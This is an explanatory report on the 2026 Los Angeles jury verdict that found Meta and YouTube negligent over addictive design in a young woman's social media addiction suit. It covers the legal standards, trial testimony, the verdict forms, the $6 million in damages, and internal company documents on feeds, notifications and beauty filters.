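# The 2026 Los Angeles jury verdict against Meta and YouTube over addictive design

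## The lawsuit and the legal terms needed to follow it

On 25 March 2026, a Los Angeles jury found Meta, which owns Instagram and Facebook, and Google, which owns YouTube, liable for harm to a woman who had used their platforms since childhood. The court identified the woman, a 20-year-old from Chico, California, only by her initials, K.G.M., and her first name, Kaley. The jurors decided that both companies had been negligent in designing Instagram and YouTube and had failed to warn of the dangers. They awarded her $6 million, half as compensation and half as punishment, and made Meta responsible for 70% of it. Both companies appealed in July 2026, so a higher court could still overturn the verdict.

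Six million dollars is very little to Meta. At the end of March, the company had $237.67 billion in contracts it could not cancel, according to *Commitments and Contingencies* (2026), a note to its accounts. The case drew attention partly because thousands of other people have brought similar suits. It also drew attention because, according to Michigan Public's *Jury orders Meta and Google to pay woman $6 million* (2026), this verdict and one against Meta in New Mexico a day earlier were the first in which juries held tech companies liable for this kind of harm.

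### The legal claims

This was a civil case, not a criminal one, so Kaley did not have to prove anything beyond reasonable doubt. For most of what she alleged, she had to persuade jurors that it was more likely true than not. Nine of the 12 jurors had to agree on each claim against each defendant, so the verdict did not have to be unanimous (Huamani and Ortutay, 2026, *Jury finds Instagram and YouTube liable*, Associated Press).

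Her main claim was negligence, which means causing harm by failing to take reasonable care towards someone to whom you owe it. For example, suppose an electric kettle has a lid held on by a plastic latch. After a few months the latch fails, the lid falls off while a woman is pouring, and boiling water scalds her hand.

To win in negligence, a woman burned by a kettle with a bad latch has to prove duty, breach, causation and damage. Duty is easy here, because a company that sells kettles has to take reasonable care towards the people who will use them. Breach is usually harder. She needs evidence that a reasonably careful maker would have acted differently, such as company tests that showed latches snapping before it shipped the kettle anyway. Her injury alone isn't enough. Causation means that the bad latch led to the burn, and damage means the burn itself and the resulting pain and medical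 bills. If the lid falls off without causing any harm, she has no claim, even if the company was careless.

When a harm has several causes, California requires the plaintiff to show that the defect was a substantial factor, meaning that it contributed more than trivially to the harm. It need not be the only cause, or even the main one. Suppose the woman had filled the kettle past the maximum line, and her son knocked her elbow as she poured. The faulty latch could still be a substantial factor, but not if the water would have spilled from the spout and burned her just as badly with a sound latch.

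This test was very important in Kaley's case. Meta pointed to her turbulent home life and said that none of her therapists had identified social media as the cause of her troubles. The jurors could accept all of that and still find for her, because her lawyers only had to show that the companies' negligence was one substantial factor among others. The jury did not have to agree that Instagram caused her depression, which is a much stronger claim.

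Failure to warn is a separate claim that a company knew or should have known of a risk and did not tell users. Even a kettle made as well as possible can give rise to this claim if it vents steam just under the handle when full, the maker knows this, and a buyer would never guess it. A warning sticker might have been enough. The missing warning also has to be a substantial factor in the harm, so jurors have to consider what the buyer would have done if she had read one. This is harder when the user is a child. Kaley said she began using YouTube at six, and at that age any useful warning would have had to reach a parent.

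Strict product liability makes a company liable for harm from a defective product whether or not the company was careless. Suppose the kettle maker bought the best latches and tested every batch, but one kettle still left the factory with a hairline crack in its latch. The woman would probably lose a negligence claim, since it is hard to say what the company should have done differently. She could win a strict liability claim by proving that the latch was defective and that the defect caused her burns. If the complaint is about the design of the whole line of kettles rather than a flaw in one, California courts ask whether the kettle was less safe than an ordinary buyer would expect, or whether the risks of the design outweighed its benefits.

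Strict liability applies only to products. An app that delivers other people's videos is much less obviously a product than a kettle is, and lawyers have fought throughout this litigation over whether it counts as one. Michigan Public reported that many of the parents and school districts now suing want courts to treat social media companies as manufacturers of defective products. Kaley's verdict rests on negligence, though, so her jury had to judge how the companies behaved and what they knew.

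Punitive damages are money awarded to punish and deter, on top of compensation for the harm. In California, the plaintiff must show malice, oppression or fraud rather than ordinary carelessness, and must do so by clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than the one for the rest of the case. An engineer who misjudges the strength of a latch is only negligent, but a manager who reads forty reports of scalded customers, works out that a metal latch would cost thirty cents more, and hides the reports could face punitive damages. Kaley's jurors found that both companies had acted with malice, oppression or fraud.

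### Why the suit was about design

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a US law from 1996, protects online services from liability as publishers of what their users post. If a stranger uploads a video urging girls to starve themselves, and a girl who watches it falls ill, she may have a claim against the stranger, but a suit against the platform for carrying the video will normally fail. For decades this made it hard to bring any case about the harms of social media to trial. Kaley's lawyers therefore targeted design features, the parts of a platform that govern how it delivers content or how people use it. They challenged endless feeds, videos that play automatically, constant notifications, and filters that beautify selfies. The jurors were told to disregard the content of the posts and videos Kaley had seen. Meta has never accepted that design can be separated from content in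 this way. Before trial it argued that the "gravamen", or real substance, of such claims is injury from content. The Los Angeles Superior Court (2025) set out this argument in its order on whether Kaley's case could go to a jury. Lawyers for both companies kept objecting on the same ground throughout the trial.

### How the courts organise thousands of suits

Kaley's case is one of a large group of separate lawsuits that the courts have put before one judge. The judge settles the disputes the suits have in common, such as which internal documents the companies must hand over and which expert witnesses may testify. This differs from a class action, in which a few people sue on behalf of everyone in the same position and one judgment covers them all. A class action would fit badly here because one teenager's eating disorder and another's insomnia have different histories and call for different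 sums of money.

There are two such groups, one in the California state courts and one in the federal courts. The state group is Judicial Council Coordination Proceeding No. 5255, or JCCP 5255. Tech Policy Press describes this kind of proceeding as California's version of the federal system. In January 2023, under orders reproduced in the Los Angeles Superior Court's *Notice of Orders* (2023), the court added a second set of cases to the group and put Judge Carolyn Kuhl in charge. That May, the plaintiffs' lawyers filed a master complaint, a single document containing the allegations all the plaintiffs share. Individual plaintiffs then add a short form with their own details.

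The federal group is multidistrict litigation No. 3047, or MDL 3047. When federal lawsuits in different parts of the country raise the same questions of fact, a panel of judges can transfer them all to one court for pretrial work. On 6 October 2022, the panel sent the social media cases to the Northern District of California, where Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers oversees them. The plaintiffs include families who want compensation for injuries to their children, school districts that want money for what the platforms have cost them, and state attorneys general.

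Kaley sued in state court, as a Californian suing Californian companies under state law generally has to. Judge Kuhl can try the coordinated state cases herself, whereas federal cases transferred from other courts normally return to those courts for trial unless they have already settled or otherwise ended. Neither judge has to follow the other's rulings, so the same argument about the same app can succeed in Los Angeles and fail in Oakland.

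Kaley's trial took about five weeks. A January 2026 count put the California group at 1,600 plaintiffs, and trying their cases one at a time at that pace would take one courtroom more than 150 years. Judges therefore start with a few test cases, which American lawyers call bellwethers, to show how the rest might fare. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Meta, Google, and others lawsuits (re minors’ social media addiction, USA)* explains that these trials show both sides how a jury responds to their arguments and give them a starting figure for negotiating a settlement of the remaining cases. A test verdict does not decide the other cases, but it matters because it helps predict how they might go. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, told Huamani and Ortutay that the worry for a social media company is that "as this case goes, so might these others."

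The prediction is useful only if the test cases resemble the rest, and the two sides have good reason to disagree about which ones do. In June 2026 Judge Kuhl approved a framework for picking a third wave of test plaintiffs and rejected the defendants' attempt to narrow the categories, according to the Daily Journal's *Broader bellwether pool for social media addiction litigation* (2026). Defendants can also settle a test case to keep it from a jury. Settlements ended the second Los Angeles test trial during jury selection, according to Law360's *Snap Inks 11th Hour Deals Ending Social Media Harm Trial*, leaving Kaley's case as the only Los Angeles test case to have produced a verdict.

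### How many claims there are

The published figures disagree, partly because they are from different months and partly because they count different things.

The Tech Oversight Project, a campaign group, counted more than 1,600 plaintiffs in the California litigation in January 2026, including over 350 families and over 250 school districts (*TOP Fact Sheet Landmark 2026 Social Media Cases*, 2026). That number is probably out of date, because by September the Daily Journal's *2 social media addiction plaintiffs will face platforms together* (2026) referred to "thousands of coordinated claims", without an exact count.

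The federal figure is more reliable because it comes from the courts. The Judicial Panel on Multidistrict Litigation's *MDL Statistics Report* (2026) lists 3,137 lawsuits pending in MDL 3047 on 3 August 2026, out of 3,312 since the group began. *Lawsuit Updates & History*, published by the Social Media Victims Law Center, a plaintiffs' law firm, lists 499 in July 2024. The number rose sixfold in about two years, and much of the increase came before any jury had ruled.

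Other totals are less certain. Michigan Public linked Kaley's trial to "about 2,000" pending suits in March 2026. A figure of over 10,000 individual suits nationwide also circulated that spring, roughly twice the combined California and federal counts above. It may include clients whose lawyers had not yet filed suit. It is safer to rely on the federal panel's number and treat the rest as estimates.

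These figures exclude people who have gone to arbitration, where a private arbitrator, rather than a court, decides the dispute. Meta told investors that lawyers for over 100,000 people have sent it arbitration demands over Instagram since November 2024. It also said that plaintiffs in some of the court cases intend to seek sums in "the high tens of billions of dollars".

### Kaley's case from filing to appeal

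- July 2023: Kaley sues. Crowell & Moring's *Landmark Verdicts Against Meta and YouTube Signal New Era* (2026), a law firm's note on the case, gives the month. The defendants are Meta, YouTube, TikTok and Snap, the company behind Snapchat.
- 13 October 2023: Judge Kuhl rules on the master complaint, allowing some of the plaintiffs' claims and rejecting others.
- 5 November 2025: She denies the defence summary judgment, which would have ended Kaley's case without a jury.
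- Shortly before trial: TikTok and Snap settle for undisclosed sums, leaving Meta and YouTube.
- 27 January 2026: The trial begins.
- 25 March 2026: The jury finds for Kaley after more than 40 hours of deliberation.
- Early May 2026: Meta asks Judge Kuhl to overturn the verdict or order a new trial, as Claims Journal's *Meta Asks California Judge to Throw out Landmark Social Media Addiction Verdict* (2026) reported. Google makes the same request.
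- Early June 2026: She turns both companies down.
- 7 July 2026: Meta files a notice of appeal.
- 13 July 2026: YouTube files its own.

ABC News' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict* (2026) described the May requests as routine. Defence lawyers who lose in front of a jury regularly ask the trial judge for "judgment notwithstanding the verdict", a ruling that throws out the jury's decision. The appeal is more serious, because it puts the case before judges who did not run the trial. They will look for legal errors, for instance in what Judge Kuhl let the jurors hear or in how she told them to apply the law, and will not hear Kaley or Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, testify again. A notice of appeal contains almost none of the argument about such errors. When YouTube filed its notice, ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026)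 reported that the company's lawyers would make their case in later filings.

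## Kaley's case: what each side argued and what the jury decided

Kaley was 17 when her mother brought the suit, and her lawyers added YouTube to it some months later, as Luciano-Adams reported in *Social Media Is Changing Children's Brains, Expert Testifies in Trial* (2026). She ended up suing four companies, but only two faced a jury. Snap settled in January 2026. TikTok settled within days of Snap, hours before jury selection, according to a litigation log kept by the personal injury law firm Miller & Zois. Reports differ on whether the companies settled days or weeks before the trial, depending mostly on whether they count from jury selection, which began on 27 January, or from opening statements, which began on 9 February. Both companies remain defendants in other California cases.

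### Kaley's account of her childhood

Kaley testified on 26 February that she began watching YouTube at six, on an iPod Touch, for videos about lip gloss and Animal Jam, an online game for children. At eight she lied about her age to open an account, and her first video showed her playing the game as an otter with a British accent. By ten she had uploaded 240 videos, according to Courthouse News' *Plaintiff testifies in landmark social media addiction trial*. She also set up nine extra accounts to like and comment on her own videos.

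Kaley's mother tried to keep her off Instagram by requiring a password for any new app, but the block did not work because someone had already downloaded Instagram on Kaley's hand-me-down phone. Kaley told the jury that she used the app from age nine to 13 without her mother knowing, according to Duffy and Delouya's *What social media addiction looks like*. Michigan Public gave her starting age as 11, but it is nine in both her testimony and her lawsuit.

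Kaley said she opened Instagram when she woke up, after school and late at night, and that she once spent 16 hours on it in a day. Notifications gave her a "rush", and she went to the school bathroom to check them. She used a service that traded likes with strangers because, she said, "It made me look popular." She tried to set limits but could not keep to them. When her mother took the phone away, she panicked because she could not see who was liking her posts. Most of her arguments with her mother were about the phone, as Huamani and Ortutay reported in *20-year-old claiming social media addiction in landmark trial* (2026).

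Kaley told the jury that all this contributed to anxiety, depression and body dysmorphia, a disorder in which a person fixates on flaws in their appearance that others barely notice. She began to harm herself around the sixth grade (age 11 or 12), and she had suicidal thoughts. Her lawyers unrolled a banner, nearly 35 feet long, of photos she had posted on Instagram, and she said almost all of them had a filter. She still spends three to four hours on her appearance each morning.

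She also said she had none of the feelings associated with body dysmorphia before she began using social media and filters, which is hard to test because she started at six. Her early start also made it hard for Meta to show that her troubles came first. Her father had left when she was three, and she had learning disorders on record from kindergarten, but most of the family events that Meta relied on happened when she was already using the apps.

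### The family history

Meta's lawyer Phyllis Jones spent much of her cross-examination on Kaley's home life. Kaley agreed that her mother had hit her a few times when Kaley did not understand her maths homework, and that her father's remarks about women's bodies had affected how she saw herself. Her older sister developed an eating disorder and attempted suicide when Kaley was about 13. Jones also played recordings of Kaley's mother screaming at her, which Kaley had posted online.

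Kaley defended her mother, who "wasn't perfect, but she was trying her best". She said the recordings lacked context and that she had exaggerated some posts to get attention. But on nearly 20 occasions Jones referred her to the transcript of her deposition, the sworn questioning before trial, where she had often given the opposite answer. In court she tended to say that particular family events had not contributed much to her anxiety or depression, although she had said a year earlier that they had. Kaley replied that she might have misspoken in the deposition.

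These contradictions concerned the central dispute in the case and probably hurt her credibility. They were evidence that her family had harmed her, but that did not mean Instagram hadn't. Her lawyers had asked the judge to keep some of the family history from the jury, but they did not need to deny it. Their lead lawyer, Mark Lanier, used it in his closing argument. He compared the companies to lions looking for the weakest gazelle in the herd, and said an unhappy child was exactly the sort of user they could hook.

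Meta also presented Instagram as a refuge. Kaley agreed that it had sometimes been a "positive outlet" and that posting when she was sad made her feel better for a while. She told the jury that she hopes to work in social media marketing.

### What the people who treated her said

Kaley's therapists were arguably the most useful witnesses on the cause of her condition, because neither side had hired them to form an opinion for the trial. Their testimony partly supported each side.

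Victoria Burke, a therapist, treated Kaley for about six months in 2019. According to Aaj News' *Social media addiction trial takes new turn with therapist's testimony* (2026), Burke testified that social media was a contributing factor and that events online could "make or break her mood". Meta's lawyer then spent about three hours questioning Burke about her session notes, which were largely about in-person bullying, stress at school and family trouble. When social media came up in the notes, it was mostly because Kaley felt it was the one place where people saw her.

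Alison Pratt treated Kaley for five years from 2020, and the jury watched a recording of her deposition. Pratt listed family relationships, school, friendships, cyberbullying, the pandemic and social media as causes of Kaley's problems. *Defense Pushes Back on Plaintiff's Addiction Narrative in Landmark Social Media Trial* (Luciano-Adams, 2026) describes two of their sessions from 2021. In January, Kaley blamed her low mood on school, loneliness, her family and COVID, and did not mention social media. In April, she reported panic attacks and said social media and her family contributed to them. Pratt never diagnosed an addiction and never concluded that either app was the root cause.

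A psychiatrist who had treated Kaley years earlier was more helpful to the defence. In a deposition that the lawyers presented the day before closing arguments, the psychiatrist attributed Kaley's struggles primarily to "significant" family conflict, according to the Daily Journal's *Social media addiction trial nears close as psychiatrist cites family conflict* (2026). Two staff members from her high school did not recall social media ever being an issue. Lanier countered with an emergency room record that attributed Kaley's suicidal thoughts to her mother taking her phone away.

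The defence said social media rarely appears in the notes because it was not a serious problem. Kaley said she kept quiet about it because she expected any therapist to tell her to leave the apps altogether, and she did not want to. That is plausible for a teenager who fought with her mother about the phone, but it also conveniently lets her side count missing evidence in its favour. Her statements in the April 2021 session and the emergency room record are better support, because she made them at the time to people who were treating her.

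Meta's statement that none of Kaley's therapists had identified social media as "the cause" was accurate but incomplete, because Burke and Pratt had both called it a cause.

### The experts each side hired

Dr Kara Bagot, a psychiatrist who specialises in adolescent addiction, testified for Kaley over four days. She said that Kaley met the criteria for addiction, including cravings, withdrawal and continued use despite harm, even though no doctor had written "addiction" in her records. Bagot did not think family and school troubles had caused the addiction, but said they had interacted with it and made Kaley's mental health progressively worse. Paul Schmidt, Meta's lead trial lawyer, noted that Bagot had spent only a few hours with Kaley and was the only doctor to reach this conclusion.

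Dr Sonia Krishna, a child and adolescent psychiatrist from Texas, testified for the defence. She put genetics first among the causes, followed by learning disorders, family conflict and bullying. In her view, Kaley had gone through a period of "heavy use" to cope but was not addicted, since she had attended school every day. Krishna relied on a three-hour interview and more than 200 medical records. She pointed out that Kaley's clinicians "never once did an intervention for social media", and that Kaley's grades improved when the school dealt with her learning disabilities.

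Lanier attacked Krishna's lack of research experience in addiction and her fee, which *Defense expert says plaintiff used social media as coping tool* (Daily Journal, 2026) put at $1,000 an hour. He also read out parts of her interview with Kaley, in which Krishna had asked whether trouble with friends and school had led Kaley to look for friends online. Lanier accused Krishna of feeding Kaley the coping theory. Krishna answered that she had also asked plenty of open questions, according to Luciano-Adams's *Genetics, Family History Behind Plaintiff's Mental Health Struggles, Not Social Media* (2026).

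Krishna was an important witness because she went further than the therapists, who had said that Kaley's problems had several causes. Krishna said that Kaley's mental health would have turned out the same without any social media. If the jurors had believed that, Kaley would have lost. Krishna accepted that online bullying may have hurt Kaley, but she classed it as content, which the jurors had to disregard.

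### YouTube's separate defence

YouTube's lawyers said much less about Kaley's family and argued that she had hardly used the product. In his opening statement, Luis Li told jurors that she had averaged 29 minutes a day on YouTube over the previous five years, according to Bloomberg's *YouTube Lawyer Sees No Addiction From Half Hour of Videos* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported that he said she had used infinite scroll for as little as 74 seconds, and that he argued YouTube was not social media and she was not addicted to it.

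Li's team compared YouTube to television and Netflix to argue that it is not social media. They said that people go there to watch videos, and that it lacks the features that make Instagram users seek approval from one another. That argument doesn't fit well with how Kaley described using YouTube. She said she had opened extra accounts to like her own videos, and that losing subscribers made her feel "not worthy".

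The figures for Kaley's use are a stronger argument, but they have gaps. The 29-minute average covers roughly ages 15 to 20, while her claim is largely about earlier years. It also comes from her logged-in account, and Lanier said she spent much of her time on YouTube logged out, including her first two years. In closing arguments, Li replied that Kaley's use had peaked when she was eight and had faded before YouTube introduced features such as autoplay. Kaley had testified that autoplay kept her watching for hours after she meant to stop.

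Bagot's testimony gave the jury a way to hold YouTube responsible even if Kaley had mostly moved on from it. She called YouTube a "machete" that cleared a path through the jungle, making it easier for addiction to other platforms to take hold. This argument had more steps than the case against Instagram. The jury had to accept that early use of YouTube made Kaley more susceptible, that this led to her compulsive use of other apps, and that the compulsive use harmed her. YouTube said her thousands of pages of medical records mentioned it only in harmless contexts, such as videos that helped her sleep.

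### Why one cause among several was enough

Judge Kuhl told the jurors that a company could not escape responsibility just because something else was also a substantial factor in Kaley's harm (quoted in Dinzeo, 2026, *Meta faces tough test as Calif. social media addiction trial reaches midpoint*). Lanier illustrated the instruction with a cupcake, saying it contained very little baking soda but would not have risen without it.

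For Meta, Schmidt asked the jury, "If you took Instagram away, would anything be different?" A company spokesperson said the jury's only task was to decide whether Kaley's struggles would have existed without Instagram. Schmidt's question is close to the legal test, since Instagram could not be a substantial factor if she would have suffered the same harm without it. The spokesperson's version is stricter than the law, because a juror could believe that Kaley would have been anxious and depressed anyway and still find that Instagram made her worse. According to Interaksyon's *Social media addiction trial takes new turn with therapist's testimony*, Kaley had to show that the companies were a substantial factor in "causing or worsening" her condition.

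The long account of her family therefore helped Meta less than one might expect. To win on causation, Meta had to convince the jury that her family and other troubles caused all of the harm, or so nearly all of it that Instagram's part was trivial.

### The verdict form, question by question

The jurors filled in a separate form for each company, and Judge Kuhl told them to treat the case against each as a separate lawsuit. The Los Angeles Superior Court's *Verdict Form — Meta* (2026) and *Verdict Form — YouTube* (2026) contain the same seven questions. The jury answered yes to every question on both forms.

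1. Was the company negligent in the design or operation of its platform? The evidence here was mostly about what the companies' own staff knew and wrote.
2. Was that negligence a substantial factor in causing harm to Kaley?
3. Did the company know, or should it have known, that the platform was dangerous or likely to be dangerous when a minor used it in a reasonably foreseeable way? The last few words matter because Kaley broke the rules by joining so young. That would not help a company that could have predicted children would do so.
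4. Did it know, or should it have known, that users would not realise the danger?
5. Did it fail to warn of the danger adequately?
6. Would a reasonable platform designer or operator have given a warning or instructions for safe use?
7. Was the failure to warn a substantial factor in causing harm to Kaley?

The first two questions cover negligent design and the other five cover failure to warn. Kaley needed to win only one of these claims for the jury to consider damages, so if the jury had answered no to the first question, it would have skipped to the third.

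The seventh question was perhaps the hardest for Kaley's lawyers. Both companies argued that no warning would have changed her behaviour (Product Law Perspective, 2026), and a girl who stayed on YouTube through bullying does not sound like someone a label would have put off. The better answer came from her mother, Karen. Kaley's lawyers ran out of time to call her, so they read from her deposition, in which she said she "would have never given her a phone" if she had understood how harmful the apps could be. Karen was speaking in hindsight, and she was suing. She also said she did not know that Kaley was on the apps, so a warning inside Instagram would have missed her. But a public warning to parents might have reached her before she gave Kaley a phone.

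Jurors sided with Kaley 10 to 2 on every one of these questions, according to Good Morning America. The Daily Journal's *Punitive damages awarded after Meta, YouTube negligence verdict* (2026) also gives 10 to 2 for negligence, foreseeability and harm. The vote on the amount of compensation and how to divide it was 9 to 3, and nine was the minimum required.

A third form, the Los Angeles Superior Court's *Verdict Form — Compensatory Damages and Claim of Punitive Conduct*, covered damages and whether each company had acted with malice, oppression or fraud. The jurors answered yes for both companies, so at least nine must have agreed. They did not have to specify which of the three applied, although the Daily Journal and others reported the finding simply as malice.

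### Nine days of deliberation

The jury received the case on 13 March and returned its verdict on 25 March, after roughly 43 hours of deliberation over nine days. On the sixth day the jurors sent Judge Kuhl a note asking whether all of them should answer the damages form. MLex's *Meta, YouTube social media jury pondering damages* (2026) correctly interpreted this as a sign that they had already found liability. At another point they told the judge that they were struggling to agree about one of the two companies, according to CBS News.

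The foreman, who gave only his first name, Matthew, said deliberations took so long because the jury was thorough, not because it was divided. He said the jurors had gone through each witness in turn and asked what the evidence showed for each side, and that no single document or witness had decided the case. Another juror, Victoria, said Mark Zuckerberg had hurt Meta by changing his testimony. "He's the guru," she told reporters, and should have known what he was going to say (AFP, *He's the guru juror says Zuckerberg's testimony sealed Meta's fate*). She also said the jurors had looked closely at what the platforms had in place to protect Kaley.

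### How the jury reached $6 million

The jury assigned 70% of the responsibility to Meta and 30% to YouTube. The two shares had to add up to 100%, and the form had no line for Kaley's parents, her school, TikTok or Snap. The percentages therefore show only how the jury divided responsibility between the two companies, not that Meta caused 70% of Kaley's problems.

After a short second hearing the same day, the jury added punitive damages, again by 9 votes to 3 for each company. It set a separate sum for each company rather than dividing one total, as Fox Business explained in *Jury finds Meta, Google liable in landmark social media addiction trial*. The two sums were still in the same proportion.

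| | Meta | YouTube | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compensatory damages | $2.1 million | $0.9 million | $3 million |
| Punitive damages | $2.1 million | $0.9 million | $3 million |
| Total | $4.2 million | $1.8 million | $6 million |

Victoria said the jurors based the compensation on an average salary over 40 years, after starting with 60 years, and considered what kind of work Kaley could realistically do. Spread over 40 years, $3 million is $75,000 a year. Kaley works as a personal shopper at Walmart.

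Her lawyers never gave the jury a figure for compensation. In his closing argument, Lanier asked for "justice, and not a penny more. But not a penny less," according to Courthouse News' *Landmark social media addiction trial heads to jury*. He told the jurors to ask themselves what a lost childhood is worth, as Huamani and Ortutay reported in *Lawyers deliver closing arguments in landmark social media addiction trial* (2026).

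Lanier was more direct about punitive damages. Judge Kuhl had told the jurors they could value the companies by shareholders' equity, which was $415 billion for Google and $217 billion for Meta. Lanier brought out a jar of 415 M&Ms, one for each billion dollars of Google's equity, and took out a few to show how little the company would miss them. "You've got to talk to Meta in Meta money," he said, in a passage of NPR's report preserved by Stealth Edit Watch, a site that tracks changes to news stories. Schmidt reminded the jurors that any punitive damages were for Kaley's case alone. Li apologised to Kaley on YouTube's behalf for what she had suffered, according to Baehr (2026).

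Victoria said of the companies, "We wanted them to feel it." They probably did not. Meta's share of the $3 million in punitive damages was about 0.001% of its equity. Lanier said afterwards that he had expected a bigger number. Judge Kuhl denied the companies a new trial on 9 June (Insurance Journal, 2026), which left the award in place for the appeal.

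## The design features on trial and the companies' internal documents

To prove that the companies had designed their platforms negligently, Kaley's lawyers showed jurors the features she had used and then what the companies' staff had written about those features.

Rachel Lanier (2026) presented many of these documents to a US Senate subcommittee in *Testimony of Rachel Lanier*, with exhibit numbers and dates. She tried the case with her father, Mark Lanier, so she picked the documents that helped their side. Reporters in the courtroom described several of the same exhibits, and their accounts are a useful check on hers.

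### How the apps choose what to show next

Instagram and YouTube hold far more posts and videos than anyone could look at, so software chooses what to show each user. It typically starts by narrowing the collection to a few hundred candidates, such as posts from people the user follows or videos that people with similar habits watched. Then it uses records of what she and millions of other people did before to predict whether she will tap on each candidate, how long she will watch it, and whether she will share it. It combines these predictions into a score for each candidate and puts the highest-scoring one first.

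Engineers decide what counts towards the score that the software uses to rank videos. Suppose a 13-year-old opens a video app at 11 pm on a school night, and the software has three videos to rank. For each one, it predicts how many minutes she will watch and how likely she is to say afterwards that it was worth her time.

| Video | Predicted minutes watched | Chance she finds it worthwhile | Minutes × chance |
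|---|---|---|---|
| Celebrity feud | 9 | 30% | 2.7 |
| Guitar lesson | 6 | 80% | 4.8 |
| Comedy sketch | 4 | 90% | 3.6 |

If the app ranks videos by minutes, the girl sees the feud first and the sketch last. If it multiplies the minutes by the chance that she finds the video worthwhile, the guitar lesson comes first and the feud last. If it uses only that chance, the sketch comes first. None of these scores accounts for the time of day, so an engineer who wanted to help her get some sleep would have to change the formula again.

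The ranking strongly affects what people watch. Around January 2018, Neal Mohan, then YouTube's chief product officer, told Cheddar that artificial intelligence drove 70% of viewing on the site. YouTube has also tried to measure something better than minutes watched. *YouTube Now Tracks 'Quality Watch Time'* (Bergen and Shaw, 2019) reported that the company was still working out what "quality" meant. Quality is hard to measure because an app can log minutes automatically but has to ask people, or guess, whether those minutes were well spent.

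Kaley's lawyers argued that both companies scored content for engagement and that this kept children watching whether or not it was good for them. In one exhibit, a Meta group chat from 24 October 2023, employees discussed a lawsuit that state attorneys general had just filed. One employee wrote that the core algorithm was "literally just mathematically optimizing for vpvs and sessions" for teenagers as for everyone else. (A VPV, or viewport view, is one post appearing on a user's screen, and a session is one visit to the app.) Employees joked that nobody had asked Meta to build 30 safety tools. They thought the company could do what the states wanted "at very little topline cost", meaning with little loss of revenue. This was a remark in a chat rather than a costed plan, but if they were right, it matters for negligence, because a careful company would normally take a cheap precaution.

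Both companies said that people spend more time on things they find valuable. Cristos Goodrow, YouTube's vice president of engineering, testified on 23 February that the platform "is not designed to maximise time", as AFP reported in The Star's *YouTube exec says goal was viewer value not addiction* (2026). The argument has some merit, because a recommender that got better at finding guitar lessons for a keen guitarist would also increase her watch time. But watch time alone doesn't show whether a viewer values the videos or wants to stop watching and can't.

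### Infinite scroll and autoplay

At the bottom of a page of search results, the reader has to decide whether to click for more. Infinite scroll removes that decision by loading the next batch of posts before the user reaches the end of the current one. Autoplay similarly starts another video when one ends, unless the viewer stops it. The R Street Institute's *What K.G.M. v. Meta Platforms Means for Liability and Free Speech* summarises the complaint as users having no natural stopping points and no need to make a new decision to continue. The obvious safer designs would restore that decision with a "load more" button or by keeping autoplay off until someone turns it on.

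A Google planning slide from a March 2013 staff meeting, reproduced by Rachel Lanier, listed autoplay, queueing and resuming a half-watched video as parts of YouTube's plan to increase daily users and watch time per visit.

Kaley testified before trial that Instagram's infinite scroll had harmed her and that YouTube's autoplay had contributed to her addiction. Judge Kuhl relied on this testimony when she sent the case to a jury, according to the Los Angeles Superior Court's *Minute Order* (2025). The testimony is weak evidence of causation, since few people can reliably tell which part of an app kept them using it.

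YouTube's lawyer Luis Li told jurors that "infinite scroll is not infinite" and that users could switch the features off, Fortune reported. Goodrow said YouTube would count endless scrolling as a failure, because it meant that people had not found what they wanted. The next day he testified that the company had designed its recommendation engine to limit endless scrolling, according to *YouTube VP defends design at Calif. addiction trial; youth ad-revenue study probed* (Dinzeo, 2026). That is a reasonable answer about scrolling, but it doesn't address autoplay, which keeps people watching without scrolling. An off switch is also a weak safeguard for a seven-year-old, who is unlikely to look for it.

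### Notifications and likes

Notifications let an app reach people who aren't using it. The company can choose which events, such as a friend's comment on a photo, trigger an alert and when to send it. Rachel Lanier told the Senate that the companies timed alerts to pull children back at vulnerable moments. Alerts can also tell users about likes, which the app counts publicly under each post. In his opening statement, Mark Lanier called the like button a "chemical hit" for teenagers who want approval from their peers, according to Delouya and Duffy in *Instagram chief denies social media can be ‘clinically addictive’ in landmark case*.

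The psychological theory is that unpredictable rewards are especially hard to give up. If a girl knew that her photo would get 20 likes at 6 pm, she could check just once. Because she doesn't know, she keeps checking, and sometimes she finds new likes. Slot machines also reward players unpredictably. Jurors saw the comparison in a 2015 slide deck by Tristan Harris, then Google's in-house design ethicist, who called such products "attention casinos". Harris was urging colleagues to respect users' attention, so the slides are good evidence that someone warned Google about the problem, but not that YouTube's engineers set out to copy a slot machine.

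A safer app could hold its alerts overnight and during lessons, and hide the number of likes. Meta later agreed to those limits on alerts in its proposed settlement with the states, according to AARP's *Proposed $18 Billion Meta Settlement Gives Families More Control*. Instagram explored hiding likes in Project Daisy, the subject of the case study *Youth Online Harms and Project Daisy* (2023). Speaking to reporters rather than as a witness, Josh Golin, who runs the children's advocacy group Fairplay, said that Zuckerberg and his fellow executives had stopped Instagram from getting rid of visible like counts.

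Meta responded that families already had the controls they needed over notifications. Its lawyer Phyllis Jones asked Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, about a quiet mode, daily time limits and blackout periods that parents can set.

### Beauty filters

Instagram's filters track a user's facial features on camera and alter them in real time. Users can see themselves with fuller lips or a thinner nose and post the result. Kaley's lawyers said this encouraged girls to compare their real faces with edited ones.

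The emails about filters were probably the best evidence against Meta, because they recorded a specific warning, a safer option and a decision by the chief executive. In October 2019, after experts and journalists raised concerns, Meta temporarily banned filters that imitated cosmetic surgery. Margaret Gould Stewart, its vice president of product design, wanted to make the ban permanent. Mosseri testified on 11 February that the company had tried to allow only effects "you could recreate with makeup" but had trouble defining which effects met that standard.

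Rolling Stone India's *Instagram Head Adam Mosseri Testifies, Says ‘Problematic Use’ Is Not ‘Clinical Addiction’* (2026) gives the fullest account of the argument that followed. John Hegeman, then a senior executive, warned that a blanket ban could make Instagram less competitive in Asian markets, including India. Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer, found the research on harm "compelling" but worried that users would move to apps with fewer restraints. In March 2020, Mosseri supported lifting the ban while keeping the most extreme filters out of recommendations.

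Zuckerberg took the same view, writing that he supported "lifting restrictions but not promoting on IG". Stewart wrote to him to record her disagreement with the decision. She mentioned that one of her teenage daughters had been hospitalized twice, partly for body dysmorphia. She conceded that there might not be "hard data to prove causal harm for many years, if ever", and asked for a moderately protective policy in the meantime. Rolling Stone India dates her email to April 2020, while Rachel Lanier dates the exchange to May.

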